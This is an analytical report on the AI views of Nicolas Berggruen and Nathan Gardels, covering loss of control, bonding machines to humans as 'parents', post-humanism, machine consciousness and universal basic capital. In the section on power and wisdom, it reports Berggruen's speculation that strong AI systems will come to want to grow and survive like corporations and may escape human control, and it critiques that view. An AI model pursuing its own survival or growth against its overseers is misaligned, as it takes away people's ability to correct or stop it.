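# Nicolas Berggruen and Nathan Gardels on artificial intelligence

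## Who Berggruen and Gardels are, and where they state their views

Nicolas Berggruen is an investor and philanthropist, and Nathan Gardels is a journalist and editor. In 2010 they founded the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles that works on democracy, capitalism, relations between China and the West, and how new technology changes human life. Since 2020 the institute has published *Noema*, a magazine of long essays, with Gardels as editor. Both men want every citizen to own part of the wealth that AI produces, a proposal they call universal basic capital. Gardels also writes about AI safety, the rivalry between the United States and China, and how intelligent machines affect ideas of what it means to be human.

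### Two careers and one institute

Berggruen made his money in finance. He told the culture magazine Flaunt, in *The Past is Always Tense, the Future Perfect*, that he was interested in philosophy and politics as a teenager in Paris, then moved to New York for "a long detour in business". According to FT Chinese's *Interview with Nicolas Berggruen* (2021), he sold his hedge fund company in his early forties, gave up his houses and lived in hotels, which earned him the nickname "homeless billionaire". He returned to philosophy by studying with teachers at UCLA. The institute grew out of a book that he and Gardels had begun writing together. They had gathered a few thinkers to help, and Berggruen decided that the group should work for others as well as for him.

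He now chairs the institute. He also chairs Berggruen Holdings, which, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Nicolas Berggruen*, is the investment vehicle of his charitable trust.

Gardels came from policy and journalism. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Nathan Gardels*, he advised the governor of California on economic affairs for four years, then ran a policy institute for two, with research stays in Moscow, Beijing, Stockholm and Bonn. He edited *New Perspectives Quarterly*, a journal of social and political thought, from 1985 to 2014, according to the Democracy & Culture Foundation. From 1989 he also edited Global Viewpoint, a syndicated service that supplied commentary to newspapers. Much of that work was getting prominent people to explain their ideas to general readers, and he still works that way.

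The institute's first outlet was *The WorldPost*, a website that Gardels edited. It started in 2014 in partnership with HuffPost and moved to The Washington Post in 2018, according to the institute's own history, *An institute exploring the ideas we need for our changing world*. *Noema* replaced it in spring 2020. In their introduction to the first print issue, *Noema I* (2020), the editors promised longer articles with more historical context than daily media allow, and listed "what it means to be human in the age of AI and biotech" among the magazine's subjects. The masthead listed Gardels as editor-in-chief, Berggruen as publisher, and both as members of the editorial board.

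### The joint books

Berggruen and Gardels have written two books together, both about governance. In *Intelligent Governance for the 21st Century* (2012), they look for what the subtitle calls "a middle way between West and East". As FT Chinese summarizes the thesis, populism and short-term thinking hold Western democracies back, while Eastern autocracies, especially China, select officials on merit but would gain from the popular legitimacy of Western governments. In the middle way, each side keeps its own system and repairs it with something from the other. Gardels likewise treats China as both a rival and a source of ideas when he writes about AI.

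*Renovating Democracy* (2019) has a more domestic agenda. It proposes "participation without populism". In a signed letter in the Berggruen Institute's *10-Year Anniversary 2010*, the founders explain that this means governments should make room for social networks and more direct democracy, but through new mediating institutions that work alongside elected representatives. The book also proposes universal basic capital, which brings AI into their joint work because the founders expect intelligent machines to separate the growth of wealth from jobs and wages. It also argues for a constructive form of nationalism.

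### How to read a Gardels editorial

Gardels writes often. His Noema author page, *Nathan Gardels*, lists fifteen pieces between July 24 and November 6, 2026. Berggruen rarely writes about AI under his own name. Most of what he has said about it comes from interviews, in which he is thinking aloud and the interviewer steers him.

It can be hard to tell whose views an editorial expresses, because a typical one reports the views of one or more thinkers at length and then adds a short conclusion by Gardels. The clearest example is *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's 2024 account of a meeting in Venice where Chinese and Western AI scientists agreed on a joint statement. Most of the piece reproduces the scientists' recommendations, including that developers should have to show their governments that a system will not cross agreed red lines. Gardels gives his own view in two paragraphs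 at the end, where he writes that money and national security fears have put AI development in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious", and that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have a chance of correcting this.

In other pieces, Gardels's own views are harder to separate from those he reports. Gardels (2026), in *We Are Already Post-Human*, credits the claim in the title to N. Katherine Hayles, author of a book on humans and their nonhuman partners, though the title reads like his own thesis. He then cites Kevin Kelly, formerly of *Wired* magazine, who thinks that the fusion of people and machines has already begun. Between the two, Gardels tentatively adds his own remark that Hayles's post-human condition "would seem to place us some distance along the continuum" toward that fusion. A few sentences restate Hayles without naming her, and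 it would be a mistake to quote them as Gardels's considered position. Gardels (2026), in *Introducing Noema Issue VII*, devotes most of the page to five scholars of ancient religion and philosophy. His own claim is that the time for a worldwide rethinking of first principles "appears to have arrived".

So this report attributes a view to Gardels only where he states it in his own voice. The people whose views he chooses to report, and how warmly he reports them, are weaker evidence of what he thinks, though they show what interests him and perhaps which way he leans.

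Publication in *Noema* is even weaker evidence of their views. In 2024 the magazine ran Shannon Vallor's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024), which argues that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what matters most about being human. Two years later it ran a piece by Gardels on the post-human, so the editor can't be assumed to agree with everything in both.

Noema disclaims any particular set of "national, economic or partisan interests" on its about page. The range of its authors supports that claim fairly well, though less so in economics. The institute campaigns for universal basic capital, and in the magazine's first issue the hedge fund manager Ray Dalio and the economist Joseph Stiglitz discussed giving the less well-off an ownership stake in the recovery from the pandemic.

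Berggruen funds the institute, which publishes the magazine, and the investments he oversees gain when returns on capital rise. He would rather give citizens shares in new companies than tax existing fortunes, and anyone who holds existing assets has an obvious reason to agree. This does not refute the proposal, which would still cost founders and investors a good deal, but it is a reason to look closely at who pays.

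### Some terms from AI policy

Gardels in particular uses AI safety terms without defining them. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers it acquires in training. The developer cannot recall the copies, which makes rules aimed at developers harder to enforce.

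Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend for it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It can result from misalignment, or from dependence, since people might still be able to switch the system off but rely on it too much to do so.

### Berggruen on power and wisdom

That second route is close to what worries Berggruen. His fullest statement is *Nicolas Berggruen on the Dynamics of Power, Wisdom, and Ideas*, a podcast interview of June 1, 2021 with Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Perry began by asking about the race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. Berggruen accepted that framing and said that technology has always been a weapon, for good or ill, and that a weapon with nobody behind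 it is inert. But AI systems, robots and networks, he said, are starting to have lives of their own, and people may be "at the cusp of losing control".

Berggruen defines wisdom as "understanding and projection together". Understanding means grasping a question, and projection means taking it into the real world and seeing what one does with it. Wisdom therefore combines thought and imagination with application. It also has a moral side, because humans are self-aware and act, and so need some code of conduct, whose content will differ between America, Shanghai and Nairobi. By this definition, a laboratory could employ excellent philosophers and still lack wisdom if their thinking had no effect on what it built.

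He thinks wisdom lags partly because ideas evolve slowly. People still live by beliefs that Greek and Asian thinkers worked out two or three thousand years ago, and human beings remain "analog" in a digital world. Another reason is that building the technology gets far more attention and money than working out its effects. Western governments are also well behind. He recalls congressional hearings that showed how little officials knew, and describes technologists who prefer to work away from government and often believe, "almost blindly", that technology makes people free. He finds most of them well-intentioned and naive. He guesses that the state and developers are closer in China, and he expects this to make the government better informed and keener to use what it learns.

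His main example in 2021, before chatbots came into wide use, was social media. The idea behind it, giving every individual a voice, was old and attractive, but hardly anyone thought through what it would do to politics. Asked whether Mark Zuckerberg had lost control of Facebook, Berggruen answered yes and no. Zuckerberg runs the company, but he could not have known how far it would reach, and without him there would be another Facebook. Someone could unplug the networks, but Berggruen thinks this is very unlikely.

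Berggruen then compares AI to corporations. Money, he says, is only a company's fuel, and its real objective is to grow and survive. He says strong AI systems will come to want the same. Society has changed what companies may do. The East India Company used slaves, and no company could do so openly now. He argues that culture can shape AI in the same way, though AI could become much more powerful than any company because it may be able to draw on far more data and transform itself. The comparison is suggestive, but Berggruen does not explain why an AI system would acquire a company's drive to grow. Companies that fail to grow tend to lose out to those that do, and he does not show that the same applies to AI. The history is also less reassuring than he makes it sound, because reforming the corporation took centuries and he himself complains that there isn't that much time to deal with AI.

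In the interview, Berggruen insists that ideas are more powerful than technologies, which without a vision are "like an orphan", but he also says that some tools are turning into agents. These claims are hard to reconcile. If ideas govern how people use their tools, paying for better ideas is a sensible response. But if the tools begin to act for themselves, good ideas held by people may not be enough, and somebody has to get them into the machines. Berggruen partly concedes this when he adds that technology has not changed how people think and behave "at least not yet". He closes by saying that people must invest in the souls of the machines and that "those souls are our own souls", which also suggests that the machines need good ideas, but he doesn't say how to put them there.

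The interview offers examples, but no measurements, to support the claim that wisdom lags. The best example is the pandemic, when scientists produced vaccines quickly and capital markets funded them, while governments acted for themselves and cooperated very little. More philosophy might not have helped, since the governments had conflicting interests as well as poor ideas.

Berggruen first proposes "a philosophy for technology". He thinks technologists, policymakers and philosophers should think ahead together, and should include Europe, India, China and Africa as well as Silicon Valley, because what people consider beneficial depends on their culture. They should question the technology without stopping it. He also wants everyone to hold a share of new companies from the start. He admits that shared ownership would settle who gets the money but not who governs the most powerful AI system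 in the world, which he said nobody has figured out. When Perry asked how to keep competition from rewarding shortcuts, Berggruen doubted that there were many real-world answers, or that anyone was practicing them except through self-discipline.

The program also suits Berggruen because he funds philosophers, and others had recommended something like it to rich donors before. In the Financial Times column *Philanthropists should treat AI as an ethical not a technological challenge* (2019), Stephen Foley called debate on the ethics and consequences of AI a worthy use of philanthropic money, but warned that philanthropy has limited power in the field. The view is Foley's, though it is close to that of Berggruen, whom the column lists among AI's larger donors with Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn.

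In June 2021 he described wisdom as slow. By October he sounded gloomier, telling FT Chinese that technology had grown stronger while the wisdom and philosophy meant to guide it had diminished. He said that after ten years of work, the world was moving against nearly everything the institute recommended. He called himself a pessimist about the short term and an optimist about the long term.

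## Machine minds and the future of the human

### Algorithms as children

In *Bonding with Your Algorithm*, a talk for the online science and ideas forum Edge, Berggruen (2018) suggests that people could keep control of their technology by making machines think of them as parents. Three years later, he told the Future of Life Institute that people might be about to lose that control. The Edge talk begins with gene editing, which lets people alter the children they have, and AI, which lets them make something that augments them or competes with them. Berggruen treats both as ways of producing descendants, so he asks, as a parent might, who these children should be and how they will treat the people who made them.

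He argues that an algorithm is in a sense biological, because it comes from people, who are living things, and that whoever creates it is its parent. Children who are much stronger than their parents "can easily dispose of us", so he thinks people who want the species to survive have to create a bond with the machines they make, which they will have if the machines view them as parents.

He bases the bond on filial piety, the duty that children owe their elders, which he calls a very Asian concept. In the West, he says, new generations are supposed to kill the old ones, just as new ideas kill old ideas. He does not much object to this in ordinary life, but thinks it could be "dramatic" if the new generation is a superintelligence, which he thinks will probably arrive.

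The trouble with calling an algorithm "biological" because living things made it is that the same is true of a landmine, which is no less dangerous to its maker's family. Children become attached to their parents because human infants evolved to cling to whoever looks after them and depend on those people for years. Where filial piety is strong, relatives and neighbors keep enforcing it into adulthood. Adopted children love parents who did not make them, so origin alone doesn't explain the attachment. Software has no such instincts, dependence or social pressure unless someone builds them in.

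A developer could train a system to defer to people as a dutiful son defers to his father, and a language model already learns a good deal about families from the enormous amount of human writing it is trained on. This is probably the best case for Berggruen's analogy, and it was harder to see in 2018 than it is now. But the deference would come from the training rather than from anything like parenthood, since the same methods could make the system defer to a stranger. The developer would also need to know whether the deference will last once the system no longer depends on its makers. Parents have a similar worry, but they were once children themselves and have some idea of how a child thinks.

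It is also unclear who the parent is. Berggruen says "we", meaning the species, but particular companies build these systems. Later in the talk he asks whether people can trust Google's DeepMind, Facebook or Baidu. An AI system with perfect filial piety toward Baidu might not reassure people outside the company.

Berggruen also proposes that people merge with the machine, and he does not separate this idea from his first proposal. He reports that Larry Page, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all expected superintelligence within their lifetimes but disagreed about whether it would be good. He doubts their picture of it as an outside species, asking whether something people create has to be separate from them. He would rather make it "part of us", because he thinks people will lose control of anything outside them. But a bond like that between children and parents needs two separate parties. If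 the machine is part of the person, there is only one, so there is no question of how it will treat its elders. To create a bond, developers would also have to shape how a system behaves toward people, while a merger would require connecting it to people's bodies or brains.

Berggruen says that he is not a technologist and is probably wrong about some of this. He also suspects that there is chance in the universe, and therefore in algorithms, so nobody will ever fully master them. That is a difficulty for a plan that relies on shaping what the machines think of their makers, although parents also shape their children without being able to predict how they will turn out.

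### Protecting the human mind

In his 2021 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Berggruen compares machines to creatures more than to children. He calls social networks "living organisms" and agents, even if nobody intended them to be. His example of what may come is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best players of the board game Go with strategies that people had not found in thousands of years of play. He speculates that AI systems might develop instincts or gain access to senses that people lack. He also doubts that owners will stay in control, because engineers could take a good enough system out of a company and continue the project elsewhere.

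If a social network is alive, "alive" means something like able to persist, grow and survive attempts to replace it. Languages and armies would also be alive in this sense. Calling a network alive is then a fair warning about control, but it has no bearing on whether the network has a mind.

Berggruen is more definite about wanting to protect the human mind. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked about some kind of antivirus software for people, to guard against collectively held bad ideas. Berggruen replied that people live physically but "really live in our minds", so mental health matters to nations as well as to individuals. He thinks that mass delusions are as old as the crusades and that the main change is that weapons have become more powerful.

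He offers two remedies. One is self-examination, which far more people have time for now than in Socrates's day. His model is Hermann Hesse's novel *Siddhartha*, whose hero lives several quite different lives and finds no final answer in any of them. The other remedy is technical. People already alter their mental states with drugs, and he expects implants and perhaps gene editing to follow. One day, he says, people may "become one with the AIs", at least mentally.

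These remedies could easily conflict. A person who examines their life decides for themselves what to change, whereas an implant that adjusts someone's mood also lets its operator influence their mind, and such outside influence was the original worry. Berggruen sees part of the problem, since he asks what would count as better and turns to wisdom for the answer, but he doesn't say who would control the implants.

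### Already post-human

Gardels writes that the merger of people and machines may be well under way. In *We Are Already Post-Human*, published on October 9, 2026, he starts with the public worry about whether humans can control AI and replies that the answer depends on what "human" means. He recommends what Confucian philosophy calls rectification, or giving things their right names. He takes the names from N. Katherine Hayles and Kevin Kelly, who make different claims.

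Hayles argues that people have always lived in a web of relations with their surroundings, which shapes what they notice, how they interpret it and what they decide. They have never been the separate, freely reasoning individuals of Enlightenment thought. Even their digestion depends on bacteria. Computers are now part of this web, and if the chips and routers all failed, nobody could fly aircraft, run the stock market or get food to the shops. Hayles concludes that people and machines share both thinking and deciding, in groupings she calls "cognitive assemblages".

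She can include a router because she uses "cognition" very broadly. On the podcast Love & Philosophy, she separated cognition from consciousness and described a framework that covers both organisms and synthetic intelligences. In *When We Became Posthuman*, an interview with her, Damiani describes the same framework as covering the cognitive capacities of all life forms. A bacterium or a router can therefore take part in cognition without feeling anything.

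Kelly says that people are already in the Singularity, by which he means a gradual fusion with machines that has no dramatic threshold and no fixed end. In his view, those living through it can't see it clearly and will recognize it only in retrospect. This claim is hard to test, because if the change has no threshold and only people in the future can make it out, nothing anyone observes today could count against it.

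Gardels suggests that Hayles's condition is partway to Kelly's. But Hayles denies that the self-contained human ever existed, so on her account technology has not moved people away from it. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, calls it "facile" to think that people used to be human and are now becoming posthuman, usually through technology. He classes that idea as transhumanism. His remark is not aimed at Gardels, but the word "already" in Gardels's title is open to the same criticism. Gardels does note that Hayles departs from the transhumanist vision in which human consciousness moves to an inorganic substrate.

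His subtitle, "From an integrated to an integral cognitive framework", describes a further step. "Integrated" is Hayles's word. In ordinary English, integrated parts are ones that somebody has joined together, while an integral part is one the whole can't do without. So "integral" presumably means more than a working connection between people and their devices.

Gardels also writes that the symbiosis, "by definition", blurs the line of who or what is in control. This doesn't follow. People would die without their gut bacteria, but the bacteria are not in charge. A doctor will kill many of them with antibiotics, despite some harm to the patient, if the alternative is worse. Dependence makes stopping a machine more harmful, but whether anyone can stop it depends on who has the switch, whether the machine can resist, whether there is a substitute, and how much has to stop. Losing every computer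 at once would be a catastrophe, while withdrawing one faulty AI model would usually be a nuisance.

Still, stopping a system can become so disruptive that nobody with the power to do it will, which is roughly how Berggruen saw the social networks. Hayles's description is therefore a good argument for keeping backups and remembering how to do without the machines, but it does little to show that humans have already lost control.

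Gardels covered much of this in an earlier essay, *The Evolution Of What It Means To Be Human*. He describes the human as a node of changing interactions with nature, technology and culture, so what it means to be human is never fixed. He relies on long quotations from Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology who directs the Berggruen Institute's Antikythera project on planetary-scale computation. Bratton argues that living with tools and with one another shaped human bodies, so people did not first have bodies and then pick up tools.

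Bratton, however, rejects the word "post-human". He says people remain when science corrects their picture of themselves. They are just less wrong about what they are, and the result may be "a slightly more human condition". Gardels later used the label in a title, although Bratton, his main source for the earlier essay, had rejected it. Gardels's underlying view hardly changed, so the label probably matters less than it seems to.

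The earlier essay is more useful on control. Gardels compares steering technology to constitutional government, in which the government can act and constitutional rule can amend or stop an action that might do harm. He wants both, and borrows the ancient Greek idea of the *katechon*, a force that keeps something from coming into being. People then become responsible co-creators with other intelligences, though no longer masters. Gardels allows for a halt, but he does not explain how a co-creator would enforce it.

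### A second Axial Age

In August 2026 Gardels placed these questions in a much longer history when he introduced *Noema*'s seventh print issue, whose theme is the possibility that a new Axial Age is beginning. The philosopher Karl Jaspers named the period from about 800 to 200 BCE the Axial Age. It was the time of Homer in Greece, the Hebrew prophets in the Middle East, Confucius in China, and, in India, Buddhism and the Upanishads, the philosophical texts of early Hinduism. Jaspers thought that people in this period became conscious of "Being as a whole", and of themselves and their limits.

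Gardels attributes the change to iron tools and writing. Iron tools helped farming and towns to grow and made war more destructive, and people lost the close communities that had given them their bearings. Writing then gave them a way to respond. Before this change, which the philosopher Charles Taylor calls the "great dis-embedding", people's awareness went little further than the survival of the tribe and the myths it passed on by word of mouth. With written texts, they could reflect inwardly and share meanings with people they had never met.

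The sociologist Robert Bellah traces how this habit of stepping back developed into what he calls "theoretic culture", in which people consider things apart from their concrete instances. He credits Plato with completing the transition, and Gardels adds that it eventually led to science and the Enlightenment. Bellah also thinks it made possible a universal ethics in which all humans are owed respect. The historian Karen Armstrong sees the great breakthrough as compassion, in effect the Golden Rule.

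Gardels sees similar pressures today. AI, genetic engineering and synthetic biology again raise questions about where humans come from and where they are going. The climate crisis threatens their survival. They have no shared framework of ideas, and they are losing trust in the faiths and institutions they inherited.

In the ancient case, as he tells it, iron and war unsettled people, and writing helped them think through the upheaval. AI and gene editing can plausibly unsettle people too, but it is less clear what would play the part of writing. On Taylor's account, writing helped because readers could return to a lasting text and reflect on it. An AI system that answers every question immediately might encourage reflection or replace it, and the parallel works only if it encourages it.

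The history is also weaker than it sounds. Gardels calls these events relatively simultaneous, but they span six hundred years, about as long as from the early fifteenth century to today. He writes that "all the great religions and philosophies" arose in the period, but Christianity and Islam, to which about half the people now alive belong, came later. The invention of writing does not explain the date either, because Mesopotamians and Egyptians had been writing for some two thousand years by 800 BCE. The Egyptians also already had a developed idea of justice, *maat*, which even the king had to uphold. A defender could say that the decisive change was the spread of reading, but that is a different explanation and would need its own evidence.

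Even if the first Axial Age happened as Jaspers described it, that doesn't show that upheaval tends to produce wisdom, because many violent and disorienting periods have produced no new universal ethics. Berggruen said in 2018 that the ideas of great thinkers often become mainstream only generations later. A rethink at that pace might be very valuable, but it would come too late for most of the decisions that people now have to make about AI. Gardels can still call for people to return to first principles without relying on this history, but he can't use it as a reason to expect that they will succeed.

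### Whether machines can be conscious

Berggruen did not say in the 2018 talk or the 2021 interview whether a machine could have experiences. He came closest in 2018, when he said that algorithms "only become something" if they become physical. By physical he meant the world of emotions and feelings, which he thinks makes humans human and animals animals. This suggests he leans toward tying minds to bodies, though he added that his view might be very naive. He is clearly interested in the subject. The Berggruen Institute's *Consciousness Convening* describes meetings in Venice in 2025 and 2026, the second of which he attended, and the institute has a series with the Times of India on whether anything other than a human mind can be conscious.

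Gardels comes closer to taking a position. *The 2026 Berggruen Philosophy Prize Goes To Thomas Nagel* (Gardels, 2026), published on December 4, has the subtitle "Unlike a bat, AI cannot be conscious." The bat comes from a 1974 essay in which Nagel, who won the institute's million-dollar prize, argued that bats may be conscious but that nobody else can know what a bat's experience is like. Nagel doubts that physical science, which looks at things from outside, can explain experience, and he calls the idea that AI can be conscious "ridiculous". As Gardels reports the argument, AI works with language, which represents reality but has no direct relation to the lived experience from which consciousness arises.

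The essay is narrower than its subtitle. Besides Nagel, Gardels discusses the neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Antonio Damasio. Edelman held that consciousness emerges as the brain, in constant contact with its environment, strengthens the pathways that favor the organism's development. Damasio traces it to the good and bad feelings that organisms use to keep themselves in balance and so survive. Gardels writes that all three share the view that language models can never reach consciousness without "the primal training of embodiment".

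The agreement carries some weight because Nagel and Edelman disagreed about so much else. Edelman thought natural selection could account for the mind, and Nagel thinks it can't. But Edelman died in 2014, before today's language models existed, so Gardels has to extend Edelman's theory to them. The shared conclusion also concerns language models without bodies, and it might not apply to a robot that had to keep itself alive. Yet the subtitle rules out such a robot too, and Nagel apparently does as well, judging by an interview in the newspaper Avvenire that the Berggruen Institute lists under the headline "No machine truly experiences the world".

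Nagel's argument about bats also makes a flat denial harder to defend. If no outside description can capture experience, an outside description of a computer seems a weak basis for ruling experience out. He could reply that bats have nervous systems and share a long evolutionary history with humans, and that a program's fluent talk about feelings is no evidence that it has them, because it learned to talk that way from people. That is a good reason to doubt that present systems are conscious, but it doesn't show that no machine could be.

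Gardels had seemed more open in August. In *Subjective Perspective Makes Objective Reality ‘Everywhere Whole’*, an account of that summer's Venice meeting, Gardels (2026) writes that whether body and soul are separate or made of the same substance is the great question, "probably forever". Someone can leave that question open and still deny that chatbots feel anything, but "cannot" is then a strong word. Gardels leans clearly toward no, though his plainest statement of that view is a subtitle, and the arguments belong to the thinkers he reports. The prize is not evidence of Berggruen's view either, since he said in 2018 that a nine-member jury chose the winner and that he was not on it.

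Gardels's magazine has published quite different views of what AI is. Seth (2026) argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. According to the Berggruen Institute's *2025 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition Winners*, the essay won the English-language award of $50,000. Two Chinese essays split the same amount, and one of them, by Xiaoben Liu, has the phrase "first paradigm of consciousness uploading" in its title. If Seth is right, uploading a mind to a computer would probably fail, so the institute can't have been rewarding a single doctrine.

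Eight months after Seth's essay, Haseltine (2026) argued in the same magazine, in *A New Form Of Life*, that AI is alive by any working definition drawn from biology. Because Seth ties consciousness to life, accepting both essays would mean taking machine consciousness seriously, but only if both writers mean the same thing by "life", and they may not. A definition broad enough to include software may leave out whatever in living bodies produces feeling. Berggruen's "biological" algorithm has the same weakness.

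In the December essay, Gardels also refers in passing to the "advent of machines more intelligent than humans". This is fair for many tasks, but Vallor would object, as she does to "superhuman", that the comparison leaves out what matters most about people. Gardels may well agree, since most of his essay concerns an inner life that he thinks machines lack. If so, he should have qualified "more intelligent".

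If Gardels and Seth are right, Berggruen's algorithms can't love their parents. They could still act as though they did, and safety depends on how they act, since a system that feels nothing can protect or harm people just as well as one that feels. But Seth also thinks it is a bad idea to build AI that merely seems conscious, and a program that treated people as its parents would seem very conscious. People who came to think of it as their child might find it hard to switch off.

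## Sharing the ownership of AI wealth

Berggruen and Gardels's main economic proposal is universal basic capital (UBC), under which every citizen would own capital. It assumes only that machines will do more of the work, so that more of the economy's income goes to the people who own them. It does not depend on whether machines have minds. Their fullest statement of UBC is a joint essay from late 2025 in the second volume of *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection on the economics of advanced AI.

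### From wages to shares

In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels begin with the industrial economy, in which workers ran the machines and could bargain for part of what they produced. Wages rose with productivity, but that link has since weakened. They cite the Economic Policy Institute's finding that American productivity has grown 86% since 1979 and hourly pay only 27%. They expect AI to weaken the link further, because a company that replaces employees with software pays the software's owners instead. Those owners are a small group in the United States, where the richest 10% hold 93% of company shares.

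Berggruen and Gardels draw on the economist Thomas Piketty, who argues that inequality rises when the return on capital, *r*, is higher than the growth rate of the economy, *g*. Suppose *r* is 5%, *g* is 2%, and wages keep pace with the economy. Over thirty years, a fortune whose owner reinvests all the returns grows to 4.3 times its original size, while wages grow to 1.8 times theirs. Universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, would raise people's incomes, but Berggruen and Gardels think it "only replicates" the pattern because the same people still own the capital. They conclude that everyone should own assets that earn *r*. They call this pre-distribution, because people own the assets before the income arrives.

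Two of these steps are weaker than they seem. Much of the pay gap since 1979 is between typical workers, whose pay the Economic Policy Institute tracks, and the highest-paid, who have done far better. And *r* > *g* widens the gap only if owners reinvest enough of their returns. An owner who earns 5% and spends three percentage points of it gets richer at 2%, no faster than a worker whose pay grows at 2%. The same applies to UBC, because people who had lost their wages would have to live on their returns, so their accounts would grow slowly or not at all.

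The founders' forecasts about jobs have become gloomier. *The Answer to Rising Inequality Isn’t Redistribution*, a 2019 Berggruen Institute op-ed with Gardels's biography at the foot, predicted that income from employment would "diminish and even disappear" where tasks were routine. Better public higher education was half of its remedy. By 2025 the founders also saw professional work as exposed, and they no longer included education in the remedy. They consider the labor economist David Autor's view that AI could rebuild the middle class by letting more people do expert work, but reply that the return on capital would still drive inequality. That is possible, but UBC would be much less necessary if middle-class wages were rising.

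After the November 2025 elections, Gardels went further in *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, writing that machines able to do what most humans do "are knocking at every door". Not all economists who worry about AI and jobs expect such sweeping change. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reports that Daron Acemoglu of MIT, long a skeptic about AI's effect on productivity, thinks AI will likely displace 10% of jobs within a decade. That would be a severe shock, but most people would still live mainly on wages.

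### Capital or cash

Berggruen has long contrasted the proposal with UBI. In KCRW's *Can we trust billionaires to save democracy*, a discussion of *Renovating Democracy*, he calls it "universal basic capital instead of universal basic income". The joint essay adds a social reason to the economic one. The founders call UBI a handout that lacks the purpose people find in work and divides society into givers and takers, whereas people who all own shares are "pulling in the same direction". But someone living on dividends from an account the government filled doesn't have a job either, and the companies that paid for the account may well feel like givers.

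The economic reason is better, though "only replicates" overstates it. Taxing capital to pay for UBI would lower the return owners keep, and so slow the compounding. Recipients could also buy shares with the cash. Trammell and Ho (2026) compare proposals in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for the research group Epoch AI, and ask why the state should choose shares for people who could choose for themselves. They offer three possible answers. People might save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership might give a few people too much political power, which would harm everyone else. And the state might be able to manage investments more cheaply than millions of small savers.

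They also rank the proposals by how much control of capital citizens would get. UBI gives the least, since people can only vote for governments that tax companies. A sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns, also gives the government a shareholder's rights. UBC gives citizens those rights directly, along with dividends that reach them wherever the company moves. Beyond that, Trammell and Ho imagine citizens owning particular machines that they could switch off, so they could still hold something like a strike.

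Control matters because people whose labor is worth little may have no way to make a government keep paying them. *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, a Noema essay separate from Gardels's editorials, uses this argument against waiting for a crisis and then introducing UBI. Trammell and Ho think the worry may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many old and disabled people whose labor has low market value.

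The UK's Child Trust Fund is a partial test of whether ownership is safer than a cash benefit. The government opened the scheme in 2003 and ended it in 2011, after the financial crisis. Existing accounts survived and held £9 billion in April 2023, but children born later got none. Ownership protected people who already had accounts, but a government can stop making new deposits about as easily as it can cut a cash benefit.

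The founders' version would also give people less control than Trammell and Ho's ranking suggests. Professional managers would invest the money in a pool and cast the shareholder votes, unless the rules passed those votes through to account holders. Account holders would mostly get the returns. Those returns would still be a good hedge against lost wages, which is perhaps the best reason to prefer shares to a fixed payment. If AI replaces a lot of labor, profits should rise when wages fall, and if it doesn't, people still have their wages.

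### Where the money would come from

The founders' favorite working example is Australia's superannuation system, which Prime Minister Paul Keating introduced in 1992. Employers and employees pay into invested retirement accounts, which together hold nearly $4.2 trillion (presumably in Australian dollars), more than the country's annual output. Average wealth is $550,000 per adult, but that figure includes the value of homes and is raised by the very rich, so it is poor evidence of what the system did for a typical worker.

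The system also depends on jobs, so a worker replaced by AI would stop contributing just when UBC was supposed to help. Berggruen and Gardels accept that they need a fund that is not linked to employment. In his later editorial, Gardels presents the Australian model as a way to build assets while most people still have work, which seems the right use for it.

In 2019 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, raised the idea of a "data dividend", which would not depend on anyone's job, and asked the Berggruen Institute to work out the details. Its consultants designed a "data dependence tax" on targeted advertising, sales of personal data and platforms that connect users. The tax would apply to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, and the proceeds would go into a state fund in which every adult would have an account. Using 2021 data, the consultants estimated that a 1% tax on revenue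 based in California would raise $434 million a year.

California has roughly 30 million adults, so that is about $14 each. To put $1,000 a year into every account, the state would have needed a rate of around 70%. The founders point out that AI has made these companies far more valuable since 2021, but even ten times the revenue would be only about $140 per adult.

They also admit that companies might leave California. This may be less of a problem than they think, because a tax on revenue from Californian users would still apply to a company that moved its head office. The tax rests on the principle that companies owe the public a share because they used its data. By that principle, companies also owe a share to people in Kenya and France, whom a fund for Californians or Americans would leave out.

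Berggruen and Gardels consider opening public savings plans, such as the one for federal employees, to everyone. But they cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings, and people with so little gain little from a tax break for investors, so somebody else has to make the first deposit. An earlier plan from three associates of the Berggruen Institute, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, would have used California's budget surplus after the pandemic, but a state can't count on a surplus.

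### The federal accounts for children

Congress already created a small version of this in July 2025, when it passed a law setting up investment accounts for children. The government calls them Trump Accounts, and Gardels calls them MAGA accounts, after an earlier name. The joint essay describes them as a $1,000 account for every American citizen under eight, with automatic enrollment, and Gardels has since repeated this description.

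Congress enacted a different plan. According to the IRS's *Trump Accounts*, any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have an account, and the Treasury began opening them automatically on October 1, 2026. The $1,000 goes only to citizens born from 2025 through 2028, and an adult has to request it even if the child already has an account. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines details for Trump accounts* gives the same birth dates from the statute. A child born in December 2024 can therefore have an account but not the $1,000.

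Requiring families to apply could exclude many of the poorest children, whose parents may not file a tax return. The IRS's *4 million children have been signed up for Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that by March 31, 2026, families had signed up more than 4 million children and requested the $1,000 for more than 1 million of them.

If the investments earn 7% a year before inflation, a deposit of $1,000 at birth grows to about $3,380 by age 18. Families may add up to $5,000 a year, and a child whose parents add the full amount at the end of every year will have about $173,000. That is about fifty times as much as a child with only the public deposit, and the richer family also gets the bigger tax break. The founders concede that savings incentives favor people who can already save, but they don't apply the point to family contributions, which could reproduce the gap that UBC is meant to close.

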